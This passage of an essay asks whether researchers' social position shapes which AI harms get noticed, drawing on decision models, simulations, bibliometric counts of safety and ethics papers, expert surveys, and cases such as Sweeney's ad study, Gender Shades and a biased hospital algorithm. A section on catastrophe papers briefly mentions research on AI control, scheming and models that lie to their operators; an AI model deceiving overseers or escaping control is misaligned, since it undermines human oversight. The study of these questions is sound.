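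1. John thinks there is a 20 percent chance that inspectors are biased in his favour. If they are, he has a 10 percent chance of a close inspection, and if they aren't, a 50 percent chance. That makes 42 percent overall.
2. Without more information, using the pass has an expected cost of $105, so he buys a ticket.
3. If he learned that inspectors were biased, the expected cost of using the pass would fall to $25 and he would use it. If he learned that they weren't, he would still buy a ticket.
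4. Finding out therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × $25 + 0.8 × $50 = $45. That is $5 better than buying a ticket without asking, so he would pay up to $5 for the information.

Now make John risk-averse. Kinney and Bright use a theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak's, in which a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Here the function squares the chance, so a coin toss for $2 or nothing is worth 50 cents to John instead of $1. If he chooses to find out about the inspectors, the worst outcome is that he hears they are biased, uses the pass and gets the fine anyway. The chance of that is only 2 percent. He has a 98 percent chance of doing at least $200 better, and an 18 percent chance of doing another $50 better than that:

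−250 + (0.98² × 200) + (0.18² × 50) = −56.30

Buying a ticket without asking about the inspectors costs John $50 for certain, so he would now pay up to $6.30 not to find out, because what he learned might lead him to take a gamble he could lose. Kelly, a person of colour with the same attitude to risk, would buy a ticket whatever she learned, so she has no reason to avoid the information.

The result depends on John being unsure whether the bias exists. Under apartheid, where the law spelled out who had which advantages, he would already have known. It also depends on him overestimating his own risk. If he had assumed all along that inspectors rarely look closely at anyone, news of the bias would change only his view of other people's chances. Kinney and Bright say there isn't yet enough evidence on this, and they offer the model only as a possible explanation of elite ignorance.

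John also has to be risk-averse enough. Yong, in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, points out that John would want the information if he raised probabilities to the power 1.1 instead of squaring them. In Yong's version, which uses much the same numbers, John is deciding whether to step in when one passenger harasses another. If he isn't certain he will ever face that choice, he avoids the information only when he thinks the chance that he will is above about 61 percent. If he started out thinking the bias as likely as not, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 73 percent, so people who know less about the bias to begin with avoid the information more.

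Kinney and Bright mention hiring committees, which may avoid learning about the obstacles some candidates face because they would then have to deliberate for longer. AI researchers may avoid information for similar reasons when they choose a project. Suppose a team leader can carry on with work that is sure to produce a paper, or switch to studying dialect failures, which will be worthwhile only if the failures turn out to be common and fixable. A free pilot study might persuade her to switch, so if she is risk-averse enough, she may prefer not to run it. Yong's result suggests that she would be least willing to look just before she decides. She would have no reason to avoid reading about dialects on a quiet afternoon, but she might in the week when she sets next year's agenda. Her social position matters here mainly because a team leader who spoke the dialect would probably already know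 what the pilot would show.

Kinney and Bright conclude that informing elites is often a poor way to reduce inequality. Yong is more hopeful and suggests teaching people early, before a decision depends on what they learn. A research group could go further and run the pilot every year, so that nobody has to choose to find out.

### Misreading the evidence, or never hearing it

A researcher can have the evidence, want to understand it, and still misread it. Liang and Wassink mention a misconception in research on speech systems that only certain speakers have an accent. A developer who believes this will blame a failed transcript on the user's accent, when the failure is just as much due to the system handling only a few accents. Grammar can cause the same problem. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. If the person checking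 the transcripts thinks that "be" is a mistake, they will mark a system's output as correct when it changes the word to "is".

Linguists call this habitual "be", so the concept exists but the developer lacks it. A harm that nobody has a concept for yet is a harder problem. Having the right concept isn't always enough for the people affected, either. Liang and Wassink's participants recognised that companies hadn't designed these systems for people like them, but they often took the failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. People who blame themselves are probably less likely to complain to the company.

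Finally, somebody may know about a failure and be able to explain it, but the right people may never hear about it. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field and that 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. So if a paper on dialect failures comes out of AI ethics, a safety researcher is unlikely to hear about it from a co-author, though she may still read it. The 83 percent figure also overstates the separation, since about half the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields. And because the study measured a divide between fields rather than social positions, it shows how news of a harm could fail to spread, but not that people ignore it because of who is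 telling them.

### Can being ignored help?

Standpoint theorists have written a great deal about dominant groups ignoring what marginalised people tell them. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, uses simulations to study how this affects each group's knowledge. The marginalised agents in her model differ from the dominant agents only in who listens to them, and have no special experience, motives or concepts.

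The model fits any choice between a familiar option and a new one, such as a choice between two drugs. In the dictation example, the options could be two methods of finding faults.

1. Everyone knows that method A works half the time. Method B is new. It is in fact better, working 60 percent of the time, say, but the agents know only that it is either somewhat better than A or somewhat worse.
2. Each agent starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round, agents who are more than 50 percent confident try B and the rest use A, which teaches them nothing about B.
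3. Agents share their results and update their confidence by Bayes' rule. Someone who was 70 percent confident in B and sees it work once becomes about 78 percent confident.
4. Marginalised agents take everyone's results into account, while dominant agents use only those from their own group.

A simulation ends when every agent is more than 99 percent confident in B, when every agent has given up on B, or when the marginalised agents correctly favour B and the dominant agents have given up on it. The opposite split cannot last, because the marginalised agents would keep learning of the dominant group's results with B.

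Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The marginalised group found the truth faster and more often than the dominant group, partly because its members had more data. But except on problems so easy that agents solved them within a few rounds, they also found the truth more often than agents in a community where everyone listened to everyone, who had just as many sources. Early bad luck explains this second advantage. If B happens to fail several times at the start, everyone in a community that shares all its results may drop it at once. Dominant agents who haven't heard about some of the failures keep trying B for longer, and marginalised agents can learn from their results. The community as a whole still did worse than one in which everyone listened to everyone, so the model gives no reason to ignore anybody.

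Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. If dominant agents discount the marginalised group's results instead of ignoring them, the two groups always end up with the same belief, and the marginalised group only gets there sooner. Wu also tried networks in which people mostly talk to members of their own group. The marginalised group was still right more often, but it generally took longer to find the truth when its members had no more sources than dominant agents. She expects that if testing one option also taught agents about the other, the whole community would reliably find the truth eventually, and the marginalised group would at most be quicker. The model also assumes that both groups face the same problem, so it leaves out experience of a harm that only one group suffers.

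The model's most important assumption is that marginalised people can see the dominant group's evidence. Kevin Zollman, whose earlier work the model builds on, stresses this in a commentary published with Wu's post in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. If marginalised people are shut out of education, for example, they may never see that evidence, and then the model doesn't apply. The same problem arises with AI companies, because a community group that has noticed a fault in dictation software usually can't see the company's test results.

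The company can even have the advantage in this model. Wu notes that the model also applies to industry scientists who read academic work but keep their own findings private. They have the advantage because they can learn from everyone, while academics can learn only from one another. The advantage comes from having information that others lack, which marginalised people only sometimes have.

### A team of twenty

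Social position could greatly affect whether a team includes anyone who experiences a harm, even if nobody on the team is prejudiced or careless. Suppose that 5 percent of the population speak the dialect that the dictation software mishears. If a company drew a team of 20 at random from the population, the chance of including at least one speaker would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. But companies don't recruit at random from the population. If only 0.5 percent of the people the company might hire speak the dialect, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and the team would need about 205 members to get back to 64 percent.

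A team that includes a speaker of the dialect may still miss the fault. She may use standard English with machines out of habit, or blame the errors on her own mumbling. Suppose that half of speakers would recognise the fault and report it. Suppose also that the company starts a routine audit, playing the system recordings of many dialects before each release, and that the audit catches a fault like this 95 percent of the time, whoever is on the team.

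| Chance that a team of 20 has | 5% of the hiring pool speak the dialect | 0.5% of the hiring pool speak it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one speaker | 64% | 10% |
| At least one speaker who reports the fault | 40% | 5% |
| A speaker who reports it, or an audit that catches it | 97% | 95% |

The audit cuts the gap between the two teams from about 35 percentage points to about 2. A team that has an audit but no speakers is far more likely to find the fault than a representative team without an audit, so the audit also matters more than who is on the team. The example therefore supports the claim that social position makes some discoveries less likely, but not that it makes them impossible.

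A weakness of the audit is that somebody has to decide which dialects to include. If the company leaves this dialect out, the chances go back to 40 and 5 percent. A linguist could draw up a good list from published research without speaking any of the dialects on it. But even a complete list of dialects would not reveal that the software mishears people who stammer, unless somebody separately thought to test for that.

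### Social position as a proxy

William Tuckwell and Shang Long Yeo, who describe social position as a proxy in their post for Cardiff University, call their approach zetetic standpoint epistemology, from a Greek word for inquiring. They treat the advice to start from marginalised people's lives as a rule for anyone curious about how oppression works. If researchers know only which of two people belongs to an oppressed group, they should ask that person, whose answer will on average be more accurate. Once they have better information about the two people's experiences, incentives and contacts, they should mostly rely on that instead, although position may still be a clue to things they haven't observed.

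Suppose the software regularly mishears 60 percent of dialect speakers and 5 percent of everyone else. A team that knows only who speaks the dialect should interview dialect speakers. If it can first ask people how often the software mishears them, it should use their answers to choose whom to interview, and it might then interview a man who doesn't speak the dialect but whose speech is slurred from a stroke.

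That screening question could miss a dialect speaker who has learned to change her voice and now has little trouble. In a reply to a reader, Tuckwell and Yeo say that people who have found ways to avoid a disadvantage are worth asking about how to do so. They would not expect to learn much about this from someone protected by wealth.

Tuckwell and Yeo distinguish putting a question on the agenda, investigating it and closing it, but they discuss only the investigation. Their approach is harder to apply to agenda-setting. A team investigating whether its speech software makes errors with a dialect can look for people whose speech it gets wrong, but a team deciding what to study next year can't screen for the relevant experiences because it doesn't yet know what they are. Social position is a crude guide, but it may be more useful at this stage than later because it tends to correlate with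 many experiences at once, including some that nobody has thought to list.

Social position isn't the only broad guide, though. The team could read open-ended complaints, check which customers stop using the product, and talk to people who hear about many other people's problems, such as speech therapists. The records of who stops matter because complaints alone would miss users who blame themselves or have already quit. Social position would add little if these sources suggested the same problems as colleagues from marginalised groups do, but the team would have good reason to continue using it if those colleagues kept raising problems that turned out to be real and appeared nowhere else.

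Researchers also have to rank the questions on an agenda. If dictation software gets someone's words wrong every day, she is well placed to propose studying the fault, but she can't judge from that experience whether it should take priority over a fault in software that hospitals use to calculate doses.

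## Does published AI safety research show the omissions the argument predicts?

If social position makes AI safety researchers slow to think of certain harms, their published papers should rarely discuss those harms. Silva and Oduro looked for one such gap, a lack of attention to harm to Black people, in 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They based their prediction on Sylvia Wynter's work rather than standpoint theory, but a standpoint theorist would have predicted much the same.

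### Counting the papers

Machine-learning conferences supplied 76.5 percent of the papers and language-processing conferences 21.1 percent. Three conferences on ethics and society supplied the rest. Silva and Oduro had language models sort the papers in two stages:

1. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. When unsure, it chose ethics or safety. This left 8,374 papers in those two classes.
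2. Another DeepSeek model reread those papers with a longer set of instructions. It dropped the ones in which safety or ethics was a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded each paper's methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned race or harm to people.

To check the labels, they ran Google's Gemma model on samples of the same papers. The two companies' models agreed 85 percent of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people, and almost always on whether it named Black communities. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was lowest on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. One author then labelled all 131 disagreements and agreed with the original label in 96. These checks are reasonable, but they can't catch the same errors in both models, and no second person checked the author's labels.

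Silva and Oduro also said in advance which results would count against them.

| Expectation | What would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety research appears. | It grows at machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety research. | Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Over the six years, 55% of race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. |
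| Safety research relies on measurements of models. | It uses evidence from people, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics research does. | Participant data: 1.1% of safety papers, 9.8% of ethics papers. Deployed systems: 0.8% and 4.8%. Audits: 0.4% and 4.9%. |
| Researchers describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem, even when safety measures cause it. | They describe it in safety terms. | 3 of 254 race-focused papers do. |

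They conclude that all three expectations hold, but the first result is less clear-cut. Race-focused papers quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so their share of all papers still rose, from about 0.24 to 0.34 percent. That growth is tiny compared with the growth of safety research. They also overstate the second result when they write that research on harm to Black communities relies on the kinds of evidence safety research lacks. Of the 77 papers that name Black communities, 21 percent use participants, 19 percent use deployed systems and 14 percent use audits, so at least 46 percent use none of these.

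The most striking numbers concern what safety abstracts mention. Only 11.3 percent mention harm to people or social groups, against 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a property of a dataset, and none names Black communities. If safety papers named Black communities as often as ethics papers do, about 40 would have done so. (Ethics papers don't do it often either. The rate is 1.8 percent.)

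### How much of this comes from the definition?

Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition of safety because AI companies' safety frameworks use it. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They acknowledge that the claim "race research is classified as ethics" is therefore true partly because of how they defined the categories.

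The comparison of 11.3 with 77.8 percent has a similar problem. The ethics class consists of research on harm to people and groups, so most of its abstracts will mention such harm. Catastrophic risk alone doesn't count as harm to people in the coding, so a paper on stopping an engineered pandemic could be coded as mentioning no such harm.

The differences within safety research are more informative. Harm to people comes up in 2 percent of papers on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), 22 percent of those on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and 46 percent of those on auditing and outside evaluation. Leaving out interpretability would raise the overall figure only to about 16 percent. The overall figure barely changed between 2020–22 (10.6 percent) and 2023–25 (11.3 percent), although safety researchers were turning from understanding models to attacking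 and restraining the sort of chatbots people use.

Silva and Oduro say three of their measures don't depend on how they classed a paper: how often safety papers mention race, which words authors use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear. But the first clearly does, because if the rules class a paper on a racist chatbot as ethics, it can't be counted among the safety papers that mention race.

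Measuring wording and place of publication mostly avoids the problem, but the results are weak evidence of an oversight. Conferences founded to discuss fairness will attract papers on race, and an author may write "bias" instead of "safety" just because it is the usual word.

Two findings are harder to explain away. Silva and Oduro's safety class includes 91 papers that evaluate models for harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly covers biased and unfair outputs, yet race is not a substantial topic in any of them. They also found several papers showing that safety measures can harm people. Methods for making models less toxic, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training all disadvantaged racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. This work was presented as ethics, but even someone with the narrowest idea of safety should want to know which users a safety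 filter works badly for, just as a drug company should want to know about side effects.

These counts are based on abstracts, so they miss safety papers that test for racial bias but mention it only in their results. The counts also depend on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who use a broader definition. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller class as safety, only 27.3 percent fell into Silva and Oduro's safety class. Most of the rest went to reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro didn't code the reliability papers for race, so their data can't show whether including those papers would shrink the omission.

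### Only 28 papers on catastrophe?

One of Silva and Oduro's findings is awkward for both sides of the argument. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3 percent) are mainly about control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy system can do), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk, and only one of those is about biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field publishes very little on the catastrophes that motivate it.

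This is right if one sorts papers by subject, but sorting them by purpose gives a different answer. An interpretability researcher who wants to catch models that lie to their operators could reasonably say that she works on catastrophic risk. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems on tasks they can't easily check, and Roytburg and Miller trace it to the problem of supervising a superintelligence. But Silva and Oduro's rules count general insights into how models reason as safety research, even when the model is a toy, and companies also use alignment training to make chatbots that customers like. Many of the people who wrote papers of these two kinds may never have thought about catastrophe.

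Adding papers on scalable oversight, the theory of goal-directed agents, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave brings the total to 181, or about 8 percent. Adding all the interpretability and alignment-training papers brings the share to about 61 percent. The 8 percent figure seems the most sensible, because the topics it adds matter mostly to people who expect AI that is hard to supervise. But it is a rough guess, because researchers rarely state their motives in abstracts.

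Conference papers probably understate this work too. According to Transformer, safety researchers often post their findings on preprint servers or the forum LessWrong because conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on scheming and dangerous capabilities appears.

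If the 1.3 percent figure were right, it would count against Silva and Oduro's explanation. They argue that safety researchers care about the catastrophes that would reach white elites, but a field with those priorities should be publishing a lot about them. A simpler explanation is that researchers publish what they can measure quickly on the models they have. Almost 94 percent of safety papers use automated metrics, which are scores that a program calculates without input from people.

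### Separate fields and expensive methods

To find out why so few safety papers use evidence from people, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. They recruited mostly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of the 93 respondents, 32 were technical researchers, 26 were sociotechnical researchers, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory.

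Researchers in every group valued studies with human participants more than they carried them out. They named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money, and the disciplines did not differ significantly on either. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. After losing a grant, another gave up on a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

Discipline also made some difference. Bo and colleagues asked how useful various methods would be for studying four risks. For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. For a serious but distant risk such as human extinction, the technical researchers' estimated preference in the same statistical model was only about 0.1 points.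 So technical researchers value evidence from people less, but they don't dismiss it. The sample may overstate how much they value it, since researchers who think such studies are worthless had little reason to take part.

One interviewee, a woman in a very theoretical research group, avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was there only because of her gender. Her social position affected which problems she chose, but it pushed her away from studying people, and it did so because of concern for her reputation, not because of what she was able to notice.

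Safety researchers could borrow evidence about people from colleagues in ethics, but the two groups seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties link researchers in the same community. To test whether this was due to chance, they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs in the real network and 21.5 percent with shuffled labels, so the divide is real, though modest by this measure.

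Their claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 52.9 percent when the field labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their field.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for a different kind of omission. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI. They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three read each paper. They report that almost none discussed the material and social conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics, and that few drew on the humanities or social sciences. One exception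 was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and scarce resources would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence. Another paper compares uncontrollable AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people.

This complaint is useful because a forecast of an AI takeover should explain where the AI would get its electricity. But Bareis and colleagues say "almost none" without giving a count, and they are open about their low opinion of the literature. They also chose papers for being about existential risk, so the review can't show that the researchers who wrote them neglect present-day harms. Like Silva and Oduro, they did not record anyone's social position.

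### Do experts' priorities vary with who they are?

Surveys bear more directly on the standpoint argument because they can record respondents' demographics. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed about 1,000 AI experts based in the United States, as well as the general public, and found that the male experts were more optimistic than the female experts. According to Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 53 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life. The women were also far more worried than the men about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about job losses and impersonation.

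A standpoint theorist would expect women to worry more about bias, but among the general public, most gender differences on specific concerns were minimal. If being a woman were enough to make someone worry more about biased AI, the gap should appear there too. Perhaps women learn about bias from working in a mostly male field, as Collins's "outsider within" would suggest, or perhaps women in AI more often choose specialisms that deal with bias. The published comparison by gender doesn't separate these explanations.

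Pew Research Center surveyed too few Black or Hispanic AI experts to report their answers separately, which it says reflects the make-up of the field. That supports the premise that AI experts come from a narrow range of social positions, at least in the United States, though the survey covers AI as a whole and not AI safety in particular. The experts also seem to see a problem, since 73 percent said the people who design AI take white adults' experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, while 27 percent said the same for Black adults.

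*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent ranking of AI risks, is less helpful on this question. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and shared the experts' answers and reasons with the group between rounds. The experts named the centralisation of power among their top three concerns almost as often as weapons and cyberattacks (23.5 percent against 26.8 percent), and 22.1 percent named disinformation and influence. The panel was 68 percent male, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. The main report doesn't break down the priorities by gender or region, but the data are public, so others may be able to.

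There is a little evidence on discipline. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in how serious they rated four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. The groups were small, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and grouped them by job, as safety researchers, academics or industry professionals, which allows comparisons between occupations but not between social positions.

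Pew, Saeri and Bo all gave experts a list of risks and asked how much each mattered. That tests how people rank harms once someone has mentioned them. The weaker standpoint claim is about which harms people think of unprompted. An expert who rates biased decisions as very serious on a survey may still never think of studying them.

### A study that could tell

The publication counts and surveys can't exclude explanations that have little to do with social position. Funders may prefer other problems, computer science may train people to study models and not people, or safety and ethics may simply have divided the work. A better study would follow the same researchers from their first ideas to their published papers:

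1. Recruit safety and ethics researchers and record their gender, race, nationality and class background, along with their discipline, employer, funding and views on the long-term future.
2. Describe an AI system to them and ask which harms they would study, before they see anyone else's answers.
3. Show everyone the combined list and ask them to rank it and explain their ranking.
4. Have people who don't know who wrote each answer code the results, then track which ideas win funding and which reach publication.

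If researchers from different backgrounds listed different harms even when they shared a discipline and a type of funder, that would be good evidence that position affects what people notice. If they then ranked the combined list similarly, a better checklist might be enough to fix the problem, but if their rankings still differed, they would be disagreeing about what matters, as was the case with Hinton. If the proposals were similar but the published papers weren't, the cause would probably be funders, employers or reviewers.

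If 11 percent of one group and 22 percent of another would list a particular harm, the study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. There may not be 175 Black AI safety researchers to recruit, so the study might have to start by comparing researchers by gender or nationality.

Comparing people within a discipline could also hide part of the effect. A student who has seen police use face recognition in her neighbourhood may go into AI ethics because of it, and a study that compared only safety researchers would miss her. To detect this effect on choice of field, researchers would have to start with students who haven't yet chosen one.

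## Who first documented the harms of AI systems?

The history of a discovery can sometimes show how a researcher came to ask a question, which a count of papers can't. Some of the best-known discoveries hardly fit the standpoint argument, but others fit it well because a researcher encountered a fault that her colleagues never had and then measured it.

### "Arrested?"

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney was in her Harvard office when a colleague, Adam Tanner, came in looking for one of her old papers. He typed her name into a search engine, and an advertisement appeared asking whether Latanya Sweeney had been arrested. She had never been arrested, and when she paid the advertiser, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, she found that it had no arrest record for anyone with that name. A search for Tanner's name brought up an ad from the same company that didn't mention arrest.

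Sweeney and Tanner tried more names for hours. According to the account Sweeney published alongside her study, Tanner guessed that the arrest ads appeared with Black-sounding names. She didn't believe him, but nothing she tried refuted it, so she decided to test it properly.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on what Black and white parents called their babies. She found 2,184 real people with those names and searched for each full name on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried Google's ads. On Reuters, the word "arrest" appeared in 60 percent of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-identified names and 48 percent of those for white-identified names. On Google, 92 percent of the ads for Black-identified names suggested an arrest, compared with 80 percent for white-identified names.

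Those percentages leave out searches that produced no ad from the company, which on Google included nearly all those for white-identified names. Of all the names she searched on Google, about 40 percent of the Black-identified ones and 4 percent of the white-identified ones drew an ad suggesting an arrest. There were exceptions, such as "Dustin", a name white parents favour, which drew arrest ads on Reuters 81 percent of the time. The ads also had little to do with anyone's record. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral ads although the company had arrest records under their names.

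Sweeney couldn't tell who was responsible. Instant Checkmate said that it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, in which case people may have clicked more often on the arrest ads for Black-sounding names and taught Google's system to show them. By late March 2013 the ads had gone from Reuters but still appeared on other sites. (Her figures describe advertising in the autumn of 2012 and shouldn't be read as rates for search pages now.)

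Her own experience clearly helped raise the question, but it was not enough by itself. Neither she nor Tanner could have seen a pattern from one search, and Tanner, whose name drew the harmless ad, was the first to guess it. They presented the finding together that November (The Harvard Crimson, 2012). Under Jeong's distinction between diversity and advantage, the discovery is better evidence for diversity, because it came from two people comparing different experiences.

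According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Sweeney recalled Instant Checkmate's executives telling her that they had bought ads on the names of 100 million Americans. Many of those people must have seen an ad like hers, but very few had the training to work out whether it was part of a pattern.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini has said in talks that face-tracking software at MIT failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study she later published, tested a different kind of software, which labels faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru justified the study mainly by the stakes of police use of face analysis and by gaps in earlier research.

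A 2012 study had found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. In 2015 the US government's standards institute reported that gender classifiers did worse on women's faces. The institute also looked at ethnicity, using country of origin as a stand-in, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. So researchers already knew that face software could fail some groups more than others, but they lacked a good way to measure how skin colour affected gender classification.

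Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two standard sets of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other, and darker-skinned women made up less than 8 percent of each. They then built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their people's skin colour and the number of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale.

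In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of parliamentarians. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The older test sets could easily have hidden this gap. If darker-skinned women are 5 percent of a test set, a classifier that gets 34.7 percent of them wrong loses less than two points of overall accuracy.

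In response to the study, all three companies sharply cut their errors on darker-skinned women, as Buolamwini and Deborah Raji reported in a 2019 follow-up. The 34.7 percent figure therefore applies to a product on sale in 2017, though people still quote it as if it applied to face analysis in general.

Buolamwini's experience may have given her the motive and a good idea of where to look, but the evidence didn't depend on it, since anyone could have downloaded those portraits from government websites. Still, as far as Buolamwini and Gebru knew, nobody had built a test set for gender classification with labels for skin type. The weaker standpoint claims predict this kind of gap, where an easy study hasn't occurred to the people best equipped to do it.

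### Workers who study their own jobs

Data workers label the examples that AI systems learn from and moderate what people post on social media. From 2023 to 2025, a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry paid 25 of them, in countries including Venezuela and Kenya, €35 an hour to investigate their own workplaces. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues write in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that the workers chose their own questions, interviewed their co-workers and decided how to publish the results. The organisers trained them in research methods and arranged legal checks.

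Three people who moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Germany adapted a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880 to suit their own jobs. They added questions on work-life balance and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. They had all signed non-disclosure agreements, so they used false names and disguised their voices. Miceli later read aloud a letter with their demands at a hearing of the European Parliament.

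Botlhokwa Ranta had moderated content for Meta in Nairobi through an outsourcing company, Sama. A migrant herself, she interviewed other migrant women there about gender-based violence and how depending on a work visa made them more vulnerable. During this work, she learned that some dismissed workers were stranded in Kenya with debts and expiring visas. She and the organisers set up a fund that got 11 women new passports and tickets home.

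The workers' experience mattered more here than Sweeney's or Buolamwini's did in their work. It gave them their questions and motive, and it also helped them gather evidence, because people bound by non-disclosure agreements are more likely to confide in a co-worker than in a visiting academic. The workers also chose subjects an outsider might not have chosen. The Data Workers' Inquiry includes a report by Alexis Chávez on being paid in gift cards by Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and one by Mophat Okinyi on what happened to Kenyan workers when the platform Remotasks shut thousands of African accounts.

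But these workers were not the first to document bad conditions in data work, since Miceli and colleagues cite years of earlier reporting and scholarship on low pay and disturbing material. The researchers also recruited only people already involved in organising, who probably had more grievances than the average data worker and a clearer idea of whom to blame. A standpoint theorist could defend that choice, since on the achievement thesis people work out a standpoint together, and organised workers have begun to do this. Recruiting them is a reasonable way to find good questions, but it can't show how common the grievances are.

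The workers had help documenting the harms. Miceli and colleagues describe themselves as a group of researchers, data workers and activists. One of them is a data worker, and they call themselves "relatively privileged" compared with the people they recruited.

### A harm that patients couldn't see

Many American hospitals used software to select patients for extra care, such as same-day appointments and home visits. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation that closed this gap, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

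PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the software as Impact Pro. The software didn't use race. It predicted each patient's cost for the following year and treated that as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so a company that checked only their accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

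Patients had almost no chance of discovering this, because a Black patient who wasn't enrolled wouldn't have known her own score, let alone that a healthier white patient had the same one. Doctors met these patients and had a say in who joined the programme, yet they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if enrolment had followed the scores alone.

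The team was able to make the discovery because it had the data that went into the software, the scores that came out and the quantity the software was built to predict. Outside researchers usually lack such access to commercial software. Obermeyer told the AFP news agency, in a story carried by the Jamaica Observer (2019), that he came across the bias almost by chance while analysing hospital data. In the paper, however, the team describes differences between Black and white patients as its primary interest. Both could be true if an accidental finding led to a planned study. Neither account mentions anything in the researchers' own lives.

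The case still depends partly on social position, though. To make sense of the result, the team needed to know that American medicine spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues note that this had been known for at least two decades, and a standpoint theorist could fairly ask who first thought to look into it.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the team on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the measured bias by 84 percent. That was an early test in 2019 and doesn't show how well the software hospitals use today performs.

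### Filters that misjudge a dialect

People who use dictation software can see the wrong words on the screen, but a toxicity filter, a program that looks for abusive text, can fail someone without her knowing. If her post disappears, she may assume she broke a rule when the filter actually reacted to her dialect.

Researchers can find this sort of bias without speaking the dialect by running a filter on harmless posts by speakers of different dialects and comparing how many it flags from each group. The most recent paper Silva and Oduro found on such harms, from 2025, is about alignment training, so the problem didn't disappear with the older classifiers.

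Silva and Oduro also cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who asked language models to describe the speakers of passages in African American English and in standard American English. The models gave harsher descriptions of the speakers of African American English. Hofmann's team adapted a method that social scientists had used since the 1960s to measure this prejudice in people.

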